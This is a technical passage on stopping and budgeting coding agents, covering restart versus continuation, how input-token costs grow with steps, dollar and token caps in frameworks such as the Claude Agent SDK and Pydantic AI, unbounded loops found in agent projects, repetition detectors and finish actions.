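Published logs of coding agents look more like the second case. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and framework. Their measure of how strongly outcomes clustered by task, which equals 1 when all attempts at a task end the same way, ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They then used the recorded runs to simulate stopping some attempts after 20,000 tokens and restarting them within a shared token budget. In 216 of 224 settings, continuing solved more tasks at the same or lower cost, or the same number at lower cost. Seven settings were ties, and in the remaining one, restarting solved a few thousandths of a percentage point more tasks at a slightly higher cost.

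In one of those settings, with 75,000 tokens per task, agents that continued solved 28.7% of tasks and agents that restarted solved 20.7%. The restarted agents had to explore the code again and had only 55,000 tokens left to finish. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried to predict which attempts to restart. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors could identify difficult tasks to some extent, but they did no better than chance at telling a successful attempt from a failed one on the same task.

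A restart point that suits one model can greatly reduce another's success rate. Jain and Vedam simulated stopping runs after 16 calls and giving the remaining 14 to a fresh attempt. Compared with one run of 30 calls, this raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 82.9% to 85.1% but lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 68.6% to 26.3%. Many of DeepSeek's successes came after call 16. Luna's gain came from a single unfinished run and didn't recur on 12 new tasks.

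Restarting makes more sense when an agent has gone wrong on a task it can often solve. In one of Gao and Peng's uncapped runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro misread an error message, spent dozens of steps repairing faults it had introduced, and failed after 82 steps. It solved the same task in four of ten new uncapped runs. A fresh attempt had a reasonable chance, whereas an extension would have continued from the damaged code and a conversation full of mistaken explanations.

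Keeping useful work can make a restart more effective. Wang and colleagues used a small model to detect runs that were likely to fail, then started again with an empty conversation and offered the new run the old code edits, which it could inspect, apply or ignore. With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, compared with 66.8% for a cold restart. It also used 43.8% more tokens than the original runs, and they didn't test whether longer runs using the same number of extra tokens would have done as well. But when Jain and Vedam cleared the conversation and left all the old edits in place, the agent succeeded in none of 20 runs on four hard tasks, compared with one of 20 without the reset.

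Neither method helps if something outside the agent blocks the task, such as a missing password or a service that is down. *F*(*N*) is then zero for every *N*, so repeated attempts also fail, and six attempts with a cap of 60 would waste 360 steps. A higher cap also helps little once nearly all workable runs fit within the existing one. On the benchmark ImpasseBench, 98.5% of runs on unblocked or recoverable tasks finished within its 80-step budget.

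A few failed attempts don't prove that a task is blocked. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, all five attempts will fail about 17% of the time. In Jain and Vedam's logs, Luna failed all five attempts at one task, while DeepSeek solved it in one of five, at call 29 of 30. An error message that reports a missing password is much stronger evidence of a block, and the password should be supplied before the run is restarted or extended.

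## Capping tokens and money

An agent that runs for 100 steps instead of 25 can use about 13 times as many input tokens, because the framework sends the whole conversation so far with every request. A step cap high enough for long tasks therefore allows a very large bill, so a developer who wants to limit cost needs a separate cap on tokens or money.

### How cost grows with the number of steps

Suppose the first request contains *c* tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and task, and each step adds *g* tokens of replies and tool results. The second request then has *c* + *g* tokens, the third *c* + 2*g*, and so on. Over *N* steps, the framework sends this many input tokens:

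```
input tokens = Nc + gN(N − 1)/2
```

With *c* = 10,000 and *g* = 2,000, the totals are:

| Steps | Size of the last request | Total input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58,000 | 850,000 |
| 50 | 108,000 | 2.95 million |
| 100 | 208,000 | 10.9 million |

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so it soon dominates. It also depends on how many tokens the tools add at each step. If each step adds 10,000 tokens because the agent reads large files, a 25-step run sends 3.25 million tokens, more than the 50-step run in the table.

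Condensing the conversation slows this growth. If the framework cut the conversation back to 10,000 tokens after step 50, the 100-step run would send 5.9 million tokens instead of 10.9 million, plus one request to write the summary. The Claude Agent SDK condenses the conversation only when it approaches the model's context limit, so requests can become large before then. Splitting the work among helper agents also saves tokens, because each helper starts with a short conversation. Four agents taking 25 steps each would send 3.4 million tokens in total, if they don't have to repeat each other's work.

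### What prompt caching changes

Most of each request repeats the previous one, so the discount from prompt caching can be large. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* describes a reduced rate for tokens read from the cache and a higher rate for tokens written to it.

To see the effect, assume that a cached read costs a tenth of the normal input price and a write costs 1.25 times that price. In the best case, each request reads everything from the previous request and writes only the new tokens:

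```
written = c + (N − 1)g
read    = Nc + gN(N − 1)/2 − written
charge  = 1.25 × written + 0.1 × read
```

The 25-step run then costs the same as 152,000 ordinary input tokens, and the 100-step run the same as 1.33 million. Caching cuts the 100-step run's input cost by 88%, but that run still costs about nine times as much as the 25-step run, for four times the steps.

This saving depends on each request starting with exactly the same text as the last. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes 30 design decisions in agent frameworks, based mainly on Joshi's own desktop program, Crewroom. One example is a tool description that lists the connected models. The provider matches text from the first byte onward, so if that list changes, the provider processes the whole conversation again at full price. Reordering the tools has the same effect. If something near the start changed at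 every step, the 100-step run would cost the same as 13.6 million ordinary tokens, about ten times what it costs when caching works, even though the number of steps would be the same.

Cached text also expires. In the Claude Agent SDK, cache entries for the main conversation last five minutes by default for developers who use an API key, though these developers can request an hour instead. A slow tool or a person who takes ten minutes to approve an action can cause the cache to expire. If it expires just before step 100, that step's input costs as much as 260,000 ordinary tokens instead of 23,000.

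A token cap doesn't reflect these price differences. The Python framework Pydantic AI counts cached tokens as ordinary input, so the 100-step run uses 10.9 million tokens of its allowance whether caching works perfectly or fails at every step. A money cap does reflect the differences, if the framework has the prices.

### Money and token caps in agent frameworks

The table compares caps in six systems. Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents on its own servers, and Pydantic AI Harness is an add-on to Pydantic AI. The entries for mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands describe their 2025 versions.

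| System | Setting | What it counts | When the check runs | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | `max_budget_usd` | estimated dollars, including helper agents | after a response | none |
| Claude Managed Agents | `max_list_cost` | model tokens at list price, including helper agents | between requests | none |
| Pydantic AI | `total_tokens_limit`, `cost_limit` | input and output tokens, or estimated dollars | after a response | no token limit |
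| Pydantic AI Harness | `SpendLimits` | tokens or dollars, over a chosen period | before a request | none |
| mini-SWE-agent | `cost_limit` | estimated dollars in one run | before a request | $3 |
| OpenHands | `max_budget_per_task` | estimated dollars in one task | before a step | none |

Pydantic AI also has a default limit of 50 requests, but that limits steps and not cost.

The dollar amounts are often estimates. The Claude Agent SDK multiplies token counts by a price table normally bundled with the software, so the result can be wrong after a price change or with a model that the installed version doesn't recognise. Anthropic warns developers not to bill customers from these figures. Claude Managed Agents uses public list prices even for customers with a discount, so the cap takes effect by the time real spending on tokens reaches it. The cap counts only model tokens, so fees for other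 services need a separate limit.

Resuming a stopped run can renew its budget, just as it can renew a step cap. `max_budget_usd` covers one call to the SDK, so if a developer resumes an old session, its earlier spending doesn't count against the new budget. A `/clear` command also starts the budget again. In Pydantic AI, a run that receives the old messages starts counting from zero unless it also receives the earlier usage record.

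### How far a run can overshoot

In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) gave a research agent in Claude Managed Agents a cap of $0.10, and the run stopped at $0.12. The service checks the total between requests, so the request that exceeded the cap still finished. The agent had made 11 tool calls and had not started writing its report. After Avilla raised the cap to $5.00, the agent finished for a total of $1.83.

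A 20% overshoot looks large because the cap was so small. If the framework checks the budget between requests, a single agent can exceed it by at most the cost of one request. That cost rises as the conversation grows, and a long reply adds to it. At $3 per million input tokens, the input alone for the last request in the 100-step example would cost about $0.62 without caching.

Parallel agents can overshoot further. If *k* agents share a budget *B*, all of them may pass the check just before the money runs out. With a maximum cost of *m* per request, the total can approach:

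```
B + k × m
```

Pydantic's *Spend*, the documentation for the add-on's budgets, explains that runs can each pass the budget check before any of them records its cost. Ten agents making requests of up to $0.60 could therefore spend almost $106 under a $100 cap.

Checking a token limit before every model call doesn't necessarily keep a run within it. A freeCodeCamp tutorial recommends this approach, arguing that a check after the call comes too late, but its program compares the limit only with tokens already used. With 14,900 tokens used and a limit of 15,000, the program sends the next request, however large. Checking the updated total immediately after that request would stop the run at the same number of tokens.

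To prevent the overshoot, a program has to estimate how much the next request will use before sending it. Pydantic AI can ask some providers to count the input tokens in advance, but the length of the reply remains unknown. OpenAI's spending controller, described earlier, reserves the most that the whole response could cost. If agents share a balance, the program must deduct each reservation before another agent can check the balance.

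Reserving the maximum cost of each request can also end a run early. If $1.00 remains and the next request could cost $1.20, the program stops even if such requests usually cost $0.30. A developer who can tolerate a small overshoot may prefer to check spending between requests and set the cap slightly below the real limit.

These are all hard budgets, because the framework refuses further requests once the money is spent. A soft budget only reports or warns. In Pydantic's add-on, `warn_at=0.8` marks a budget as nearly spent at 80% but never blocks a request, and a budget with no ceiling only keeps a total. A balance shown to the model, as in AutoGPT, is also soft. Pydantic's example code for an intermediate approach holds the next request after a warning until a person approves it.

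### Spending that never reaches the total

A hard cap works only if the total it checks is correct. Joshi lists several ways the total can be wrong, but presents them as design choices and special cases, not measured failures. Crewroom passed Joshi's own test of cost tracking. Documentation for other frameworks describes some of the same problems.

Spending can exceed a cap that counts only the replies the agent keeps. If a connection drops halfway through a reply and the framework retries, the provider may charge for both attempts. Pydantic's add-on also counts replies the framework received and rejected. It can still undercount an interrupted reply, because many providers report output tokens only at the end.

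An unknown price is more dangerous if the framework treats it as zero. An agent that uses a newly released model could then run indefinitely under a $5 cap, because its recorded cost would never rise. Pydantic's add-on counts such requests as free by default, though it issues a warning and records how many there were. Developers can set `on_unpriced='raise'` to make the run fail instead. Crewroom and Claude Managed Agents refuse to start a capped run with an unpriced model. Some models are free, such as those running on the developer's own computer, so the framework has to distinguish a price of zero from a missing price. In either case, a token cap is a backup if the model reports its usage.

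Helper agents create another gap if the framework doesn't charge their requests to the agent that started them. The Claude Agent SDK includes helpers in its budget, and recent versions also stop background helpers when the budget runs out. Its `total_cost_usd` field includes helpers but `usage` doesn't, so a developer who builds a custom limit from `usage` would miss the helpers' tokens. Joshi once saw calls for background safety checks and memory that weren't included in any task's cost. Docker's agent software charges every agent in a run to one overall budget, and developers can add separate named budgets for particular agents.

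Checking the total only after the main agent replies also causes a delay. If a reply starts several helpers, they can spend money for an hour before the next check. Joshi's alternative is to check after tools finish too, which stops the run closer to its cap. Long-running helpers need to check the shared total before their own requests.

The total can also be too high. When Claude calls several tools at once, the SDK may produce several messages that all carry the usage figures for the same request. Adding them together counts that request more than once, so a custom limit would stop the run too soon. Anthropic advises developers to count each message ID only once.

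If the Claude Code process crashes, its final result may report a cost of zero. A supervising program that uses that figure and restarts the task with a full budget won't count the money spent on the first attempt. The program should save the running total outside the agent process and subtract it from the new budget.

### Retries that multiply

Frameworks normally retry a request when the provider is overloaded or the connection fails. If two layers each do this, their retry limits multiply. Joshi found this in Crewroom by routing requests for the model provider through a small relay program that answered every one with an overload error.

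Crewroom's request code tried three times before reporting a failure to the agent loop, which waited and called the code again, for six rounds in total. Crewroom therefore sent 18 requests over four to five minutes. The command-line counter restarted each round and never went above "2 of 3", and the log recorded a failure "after 3 attempts", so a person watching the run would not have known about the other 15 requests.

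One author ran this test on his own unreleased software, and nobody outside the project repeated it. The relay answered all the requests itself, so they cost nothing. The result shows how the multiplication happens in one program, but not how common it is in others.

Providers often don't charge for a request they reject immediately. Retries are more expensive when the provider processes each request before the connection breaks or the framework discards the reply. In the earlier example, the request at step 50 contains 108,000 tokens. If the provider charged for 18 attempts at that step, without caching, it would bill for 1.94 million input tokens, more than twice the total for a normal 25-step run.

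Pydantic AI's step cap, like LangGraph's, can fail to count these requests. The default limit of 50 counts only responses added to the run's history, so it leaves out retries by the provider's software or the network library. At 18 attempts per step, 50 steps could make up to 900 requests. A job scheduler that ran each failing job up to three times would raise the maximum to 2,700.

Joshi recommends limiting the total time and number of attempts for each failure, and letting only one layer retry it. Crewroom limited time and attempts but let more than one layer retry. A developer can turn off retries in either the network library or the agent loop, and count all requests sent with a single counter. That counter also needs a limit, because a retry loop without one may never return to the budget check.

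### Limits for a run and limits for an account

Even a correct cap on each run doesn't limit a company's total bill. A thousand runs with a budget of $5 each can cost $5,000. A daily limit on the whole account prevents that, but without a cap on each run, one runaway agent can use up the day's money and stop all the others. Developers who run many agents therefore need both kinds of limit.

According to Daniel Vaughan's *Rollout Token Budgets* (2026), OpenAI's command-line coding agent, Codex CLI, once had no cap on the total cost of a session. It had a shared pool of credits for the account and a setting that controlled the length of each conversation. A main agent and its helpers all drew on the same pool, and none had access to the others' usage. OpenAI later added a token budget for the session.

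Pydantic's add-on can apply several limits at once. An example in its documentation sets limits of $5 per run, $100 a day for the whole application, $2,000 a month and $10 a day per customer. The framework refuses a request if any of these budgets has run out.

The daily limit works across several computers only if they share a counter. By default, the add-on keeps the total in the memory of one process. If 20 processes each have a daily limit of $100, they can spend $2,000 between them, and restarting a process resets its total to zero. Developers can store the total in a Redis or PostgreSQL database instead. If the add-on can't read that database, it refuses the request because it can't check how much money remains.

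A provider's usage report can't replace these checks, because it lists requests only after they have happened. A company can use it to compare its own records with the bill, but not to stop an agent's next request. A budget in Claude Managed Agents can stop a single session, but it doesn't cover a day's work or a whole organisation. Developers can't add a budget to a session that started without one.

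### Reports of very large bills

Tutorials often justify budgets with stories of runaway agents. The freeCodeCamp tutorial describes four agents that ran for eleven days in 2025 and cost $47,000, and a Claude Code loop that cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours. The tutorial names no company, gives no source for either figure and includes no account from anyone involved. Neither story has been traced to its origin, so they are poor evidence of what runaway agents have cost.

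The amounts are at least possible. A request with 200,000 input tokens costs roughly $0.60 at $3 per million tokens. At that price, $47,000 would pay for one request every 12 seconds for eleven days, which four agents with long conversations could make. The second story would require about 90 to 280 such requests every minute, which would take many agents working in parallel. If every new agent had received its own budget, a cap on each run would have done little to limit the spending.

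## Loops: catching repetition and the paths a cap misses

A step cap can't stop a loop that runs in code the cap doesn't count. Such a loop ends only if the model or a tool happens to return a result that stops it, so it needs its own limit. More often, the cap does cover the loop, but the agent repeats itself until it reaches the cap, wasting those steps. A detector that checks for repetition can end the run sooner.

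### Searching code for loops without a limit

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for uncovered loops in 6,549 Python agent projects on GitHub that were built with any of eight frameworks. Their program, IAL-Scan (short for "infinite agentic loop"), reads source code without running it.

IAL-Scan first records every loop, model call, tool call, limit and exit in a project, along with any data that accumulates, such as a message list. Many connections between these parts don't appear in the code. For example, a developer may define a tool in one file and let LangGraph call it. IAL-Scan therefore has rules for how each framework passes control from one part to the next.

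It then builds a graph of these connections and looks for cycles, paths that lead back to where they started. It keeps a cycle only if an agent can reach it and each pass can call a model or tool or add to the stored data. It discards ordinary program loops, such as those that page through search results.

The last test, bound coverage, is whether a limit restricts the repeated path of a cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count, because the model may never produce that output. A limit elsewhere in the program doesn't count if the cycle can continue without using it up. A framework's default limit counts if it applies to the cycle.

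This process left 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then cut these to 74 alerts by filtering out the ones that looked harmless. Two of the researchers read the code behind each alert and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

| What keeps the loop going | Cases | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected reply | 17 | 10 |
| The model's requests for more tools | 16 | 11 |
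| Agents messaging each other with no turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| A cycle in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages fed back into the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Nested runs, delegation or an evaluator's feedback | 5 | 4 |

One of the retry cases is in a project called LiteRAG. Its planner asks the model for a plan and asks again whenever it can't parse the reply or rejects the plan. The code ignores parsing errors and never counts the attempts. If the model makes the same formatting mistake every time, the planner never finishes.

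### A loop inside a model call

The main example in Hou and colleagues' study comes from a project called Bisheng. It has a wrapper, a piece of code that stands between the agent and the model provider and is supposed to behave like a single model call. For one provider, Moonshot, the wrapper contains its own loop. In simplified form:

```
finish_reason = None
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
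    reply = call_model(messages)
    finish_reason = reply.finish_reason
    for each tool call in reply:
        if it is a web search:
            add the reply and a tool message to messages
        else:
            break
return reply
```

The provider sets `finish_reason` to show why the model stopped writing, and "tool_calls" means the model has requested a tool. Each time the model requests a web search, the wrapper adds to the message list and calls the model again. If the model requests a different tool, `break` exits only the inner `for` loop, and the outer loop sends the model the same messages again.

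An agent framework that uses this wrapper can't count those calls. It sends one request, waits for one reply, and adds one to its step counter. If the wrapper starts looping in step 3, a cap of 10 steps won't stop it, because step 3 never ends.

The cap's guarantee holds only if every step finishes, so it fails here as it does when a tool hangs. The computer-checked proof by Liu (2026) in *λ_A*, a mathematical model of agent programs, relies on the same assumption. The Bisheng wrapper would need its own limit on calls or time to satisfy it.

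### Why an inner cap doesn't bound an outer loop

A cap can also be on the wrong one of two nested loops. Suppose an agent writes a report, and an evaluator, which is another model, either approves it or sends it back:

```
repeat:
    report = run_agent(task, feedback, max_turns=10)
    feedback = evaluate(report)
until feedback is "approved"
```

The agent can't make more than ten model calls per report, but nothing limits the number of reports. If the evaluator never approves one, the program keeps starting new runs, each allowed another ten calls. After 100 reports, it could have made 1,000 agent calls and 100 evaluator calls without exceeding the cap on any run. Limiting the outer loop to five reports would cap the total at 55 calls.

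PraisonAI, another agent framework, limits its outer loop to 20 passes by default through `max_iterations`, according to its *Autonomous Loops* documentation. Within each pass, an inner loop runs tools until the model stops calling them. A run can therefore make more than 20 model calls, and capping the total requires a limit on the inner loop too.

A developer can check a program by starting at each place where it calls a model and working outward through every loop around that call. Each loop needs a counter that changes on every pass, whatever the model returns, and eventually stops the loop. A coding agent can help with this search but will miss some cases. In the 264 projects with candidates, OpenAI's Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures, raised 140 alerts, and hit a time limit or an error in 75 projects.

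### What reading the code can establish

Hou and colleagues confirmed the failures by reading code, and they don't report that any of the 68 failed to stop when run. "Infinite" therefore means the reviewers found a path that could repeat without a strong limit. Many of these loops may end quickly in practice because the model usually returns a valid plan or stops requesting tools. The study lists excessive API charges as a possible effect of 65 cases but didn't measure any charges.

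Reviewers can also overlook a limit. In the six alerts they rejected, the limit was set indirectly, such as by a counter outside the loop or a default setting. The two reviewers initially agreed on 94.6% of the alerts and settled the rest by discussion.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched, which is probably an underestimate. Hou and colleagues checked alerts from Codex and from a second method based on a language model and found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed, but this check couldn't reveal failures that all three methods missed. The language model's filtering in IAL-Scan also varied, and three runs on the same 340 candidates found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. The search also left out loops that make no progress for reasons that don't show in the code.

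### Why LangGraph appears so often

LangGraph has the most confirmed cases, 23 in 16 projects, even though it sets a limit on every run. Hou and colleagues knew about default limits, and rejected one alert because an agent built on OpenAI's SDK had a default limit of three iterations. They don't explain the LangGraph cases one by one, but their examples and LangGraph's way of counting suggest some explanations.

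A loop may run inside a single node, so that all its passes fall within one round. One of the published examples, NVIDIA's `ai-virtual-assistant`, appears to work this way. Its code takes a graph's state and configuration, as a LangGraph node does, and then enters a `while True` loop. If the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again. No recursion limit can stop this loop, because the round doesn't end while the loop is running.

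The loop may also be outside the graph. If a program starts the graph again whenever it rejects the result, each start gets a new count, as in the evaluator example.

Some of the 23 may be ordinary cycles between a model node and a tool node, which IAL-Scan specifically checks for. LangGraph's default limit stops those cycles, so they aren't infinite, and the number of LangGraph cases that truly have no limit is unknown. Cycles that the default stops could still be expensive. Under the newer Python default, LangChain's ready-made agent can make about 500 model calls. If the first request has 10,000 tokens and each step adds 200, those calls send about 30 million input tokens, which cost about $90 at $3 per million without caching.

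Developers can also weaken the default limit by raising it. LangChain's troubleshooting page tells developers who hit the limit unexpectedly to look for a cycle in their graph. For complex graphs, it shows how to set a higher limit, using 1,000 as the example. If the cause is a cycle the developer hasn't looked for, a higher limit only lets the run continue longer and cost more before it fails.

### Stopping rules in public configurations

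Many developers describe an agent in a configuration file, which lists its model, instructions, tools and limits. Liu collected 835 such files from GitHub and used a program to look for a tool that ends the run. The program flagged 483 files without one:

| Other way to stop | Files |
|---|---|
| None found | 88 |
| Only an iteration limit | 95 |
| Stopping rules in the framework's own code | 300 |

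The 95 agents with only an iteration limit will stop, but their configuration files define no way to finish cleanly before the limit. The 300 files may not include everything that determines when an agent stops. CrewAI, for instance, decides in its Python code when an agent has finished, so a correct file doesn't need to mention it.

The 88 files are good candidates for inspection, but they don't prove that 88 agents run without limits. Liu estimates that fewer than 5% of the 88 are false alarms. Liu also checked 50 of the program's findings by hand, and in 23 the supposedly missing setting was elsewhere, for example in Python code. Those 50 findings concerned missing instructions, models and step settings, and none concerned a missing way to finish. Most current frameworks also end a run when the model replies without requesting a tool, and a configuration file has no reason to state this.

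### How a repetition detector works

Suppose an agent with a cap of 100 steps makes the same call at every step from step 11 onward. With the message sizes from the earlier cost example, the run sends 10.9 million input tokens before the cap ends it. If the framework stops the run after four identical calls, at step 14, it sends about 322,000, or 3% as many.

*DeLoop* (2026) defines the kind of step such a detector should find. A step is a repeat if its tool call, arguments and result all match those of an earlier step:

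```
signature(t) = (tool and arguments at step t, result at step t)
step t is a repeat if signature(t) = signature(s) for some s < t
```

In one example, an agent had to count groups of servers on a grid and mark each server it had visited. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found. Each search returned the same coordinates, so the last two gave it no new information. A call that returned a different server would not have been a repeat, even if the call itself was the same.

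Detectors usually wait for several repeats, because one may be harmless. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* describes a detector that is on by default and checks everything since the user's last message. The table compares it with *Tool-loop detection* from OpenClaw, an open-source agent program in which most detection is off by default.

| Pattern | OpenHands: stuck after | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
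| Same call, same result | 4 | warns at 10, blocks at 20 |
| Same call, error each time | 3 | as above, but blocks calls to an unavailable tool after 10 |
| Two calls alternating | 6 | warns at 10, blocks at 20 |
| Agent messages with no progress | 3 | no separate check |
| Polling with no change in status | no separate check | warns at 10, blocks at 20 |

OpenHands detects identical calls by comparing the last four actions with each other and the last four results with each other. For repeated errors, it requires only three matching actions, since an error is already a sign of trouble.

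An agent that switches between two files never makes the same call twice in a row, so alternation needs its own check. In a 2025 copy of its code, OpenHands checks whether steps 1, 3 and 5 of the last six match and whether steps 2, 4 and 6 match. That is three cycles, but the current documentation gives the threshold as six.

A check for unchanged state compares the results of calls. OpenClaw warns when the agent repeats a call with the same arguments, but blocks it only if the results are identical too. When comparing the results of shell commands, it ignores details that change every time, such as duration and process ID. It also has a final threshold of 30 calls without progress across all its detectors.

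Small differences in these rules determine which loops a detector finds. No check in the 2025 OpenHands code catches an agent that keeps reading files A, B and C in turn. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that would catch this loop. It turns each call and its arguments into a short code, keeps the codes of the last 20 calls, and looks for one that occurs three times. The developers added it after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist, which their step limits caught only much later. Because the short code leaves out the call's result, the detector would also flag an agent that runs the same tests after each of three edits, even if more tests passed each time.

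Condensing a conversation that has grown too long can restart a loop, because the summary may omit the failed attempts. OpenClaw therefore has a separate guard, on by default, that checks the first three calls after condensing and ends the run if all three have the same arguments and results.

### False alarms: waiting for a slow build

Repeating a call is sometimes the right thing to do. Suppose an agent starts a ten-minute build and checks its progress every 30 seconds with the same command. The output changes each time, from 120 files compiled to 260, then 410, then 530. The loop detector in the 2025 OpenHands code ignored the output and compared results by the command and its exit code, which only shows whether the command succeeded. If the agent's accompanying comments also matched, the detector would flag the run as a loop after four successful checks, 90 seconds after the first.

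OpenHands now compares the content of the results, so the growing file count would prevent this alarm. A status tool that returns only "running" would still trigger it. OpenRouter, a company that provides access to many models, lets developers exempt such a tool from its loop detector. According to its *Doom-Loop Detection* documentation, setting `loopKey: false` on the tool stops the detector from counting its calls.

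That exemption also lets through polling that has become a real loop. On Google's AI developer forum, the bug report *Bug: command_status permanently returns "RUNNING" for completed background commands* describes an agent that started a command and kept checking its status. The command finished, but the status tool kept returning "RUNNING", and the user had to cancel the run. The agent's calls and results were the same as they would have been during a slow build, so comparing past steps can't distinguish the two cases. A polling tool therefore needs a time limit based on how long the job should take.

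Detectors that look for repeated text can also stop valid work. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user of the coding program Cursor reported that it had cut off an answer containing an internet address written in binary, with a long run of zeros. The reply on Cursor's forum called the cutoff a likely false positive.

### Misses: the same futile act in new words

An agent can repeat itself without repeating its exact calls. It might search for "easy healthy recipe", then "simple nutritious recipe", then "quick recipe that is good for you", and get the same useless page each time. OpenRouter says its detector misses loops with changing inputs. A new timestamp in each call is enough to hide a loop.

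OpenHands can miss a loop even when the commands are identical. It compares each action's tool, content and "thought", the comment the model writes alongside the call. If the model explains the same failed command differently each time, the actions don't match.

Developers can remove some of these differences before the comparison. With OpenRouter's `loopKey` setting, they can ignore capitalization and extra spaces when comparing a search tool's calls, or compare only the arguments that matter. This won't match the three recipe searches, because they use different words.

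A detector can also measure how many words two texts share. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two texts, and treats reasoning as stagnant if the result exceeds 75%. "Check the build status" and "See whether compilation finished" would score zero because they share no words, though they mean nearly the same thing. The study also found that one model made the same call three or more turns in a row in 12.4% of its samples.

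Another model can compare the meanings of an agent's outputs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used this approach for agents that kept submitting the same answer. After three or more submissions in a row with no other tool calls between them, GPT-4o-mini judged whether they all meant the same thing. If it judged them equivalent, the framework ended the run. This catches reworded repeats, but each check requires a model call, and one wrong judgment can stop an agent that was still making progress.

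None of these methods will catch an agent that tries something genuinely new at every step on a task it can't complete.

### What to do when the detector finds a loop

The framework can warn the agent before ending the run. In OpenRouter's recommended settings, the second identical call only notifies the developer. The framework blocks the third call and tells the model why, then ends the run at the sixth. OpenRouter notes that blocking calls without a final stop can create another loop, because the model may keep requesting the same one.

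A warning can sometimes end a loop. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that uses open models to process genetic data. The agent tended to repeat a tool call after it had finished its work. When the framework detected this, it prompted the model to write its summary. That ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and the other two ran until they reached the cap on calls. All 14 came from six sessions with one system, so the success rate may be very different elsewhere.

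*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) used a gentler rule for calls that succeed. The framework reminded the agent after five identical calls of any kind, but ended the run only after eight identical calls that failed in the same way. An agent polling a slow build could therefore carry on after the reminder, but an agent stuck repeating a successful call would also continue until it reached the step cap.

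The thresholds also depend on the model. OpenClaw recommends turning on its main detector for smaller models and says the strongest models rarely need it.

### Stopping when the answer stops changing

Some agents keep revising a text rather than repeating tool calls. In a writer-critic loop, one model writes a draft, another criticises it, and the first revises it. Developers usually end the loop after a fixed number of rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tests a rule that ends it when the draft's meaning stops changing.

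The rule uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. If *e*ₜ is the embedding of draft *t*, the distance from the previous draft is:

```
d(t) = 1 − cos(e(t), e(t − 1))
```

The loop stops when this distance is below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped after the fourth draft instead of the sixth. By then the answer had grown from 16 words to 162.

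Shrivastava tested several stopping rules on 60 questions that require facts from more than one passage. The table compares the rules with always running six rounds. A judging model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the six-round answers averaged 0.670.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Fixed cap of 3 | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
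| Meaning stops changing | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| The critic approves | 6 | 0% | 0 |
| Meaning, critic's approval and score combined | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |

The semantic rule, which stopped a run once the meaning of the drafts settled, saved 38% of tokens with no detectable loss of quality. But a fixed cap of three rounds saved more and scored about the same, and the first draft used the fewest tokens and scored highest. The critic's approval never ended a run early. The combined rule used fewer rounds than the semantic rule but more than twice the tokens of the six-round baseline, because the judging model had to score every draft.

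These results may not apply to longer work. The questions had short answers that a single draft could often get right, and the same small 8-billion-parameter model wrote and judged the drafts. Choosing each question's best-scoring draft afterwards would have raised the average score by 0.115. Some of that gain is probably noise, since the highest of several imprecise scores tends to be too high.

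Shrivastava also proved that the loop always ends, but the proof relies on an unconditional cap on rounds, which works like any other step cap, and not on the drafts' meaning. In an earlier version of the project, Shrivastava claimed that the drafts must converge on a fixed answer, but withdrew the claim because nothing guarantees that a language model changes its text less with each revision. In the tests, the distances shrank on average, but they shrank at every round in only about 5% of runs.

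## Letting the agent declare that it is finished

Unlike a cap or a budget, a finish action can depend on the state of the work, but the model can misjudge that state. Agents stop before finishing required work, or keep working long after the result is correct. A model can also end a run by accident, or try to end it in a form that the framework doesn't recognise.

### Four forms of finish action

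The simplest finish action is a reply without a tool call. In the OpenAI Agents SDK and the Claude Agent SDK, the loop continues as long as the model requests tools and ends when it replies with only text. The model needs no explanation of this rule, but any remark without a tool call can end the run before the task is done. Suppose an agent has to move a meeting and notify the participants. If it moves the meeting and then writes "Next, I'll notify everyone" without calling the notification tool, the run ends before anyone is notified. A question to the user or a refusal also ends the run. To detect refusals, Anthropic recommends checking the `stop_reason` field of the result.

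An agent can also keep running after it has finished. If the model attaches a tool call to its closing message, for example to tick off the last item on a to-do list, the framework runs the tool and requests another reply. The closing message may also count toward the step cap. Anthropic advises developers to allow one turn for each reply that uses tools, plus one for the final text. In the earlier example of an agent repairing tests, a cap of 3 would let the agent fix the code but end the run with an error and no final response. Anthropic's documentation has also described `max_turns` as counting only the turns with tools, so it is safer to allow the extra turn.

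*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) found that Pipecat, a framework for voice agents, calls the model again after a tool call only if the tool returns a non-empty value. A search tool that returns an empty list could therefore end the cycle and leave the agent silent when it should try another search.

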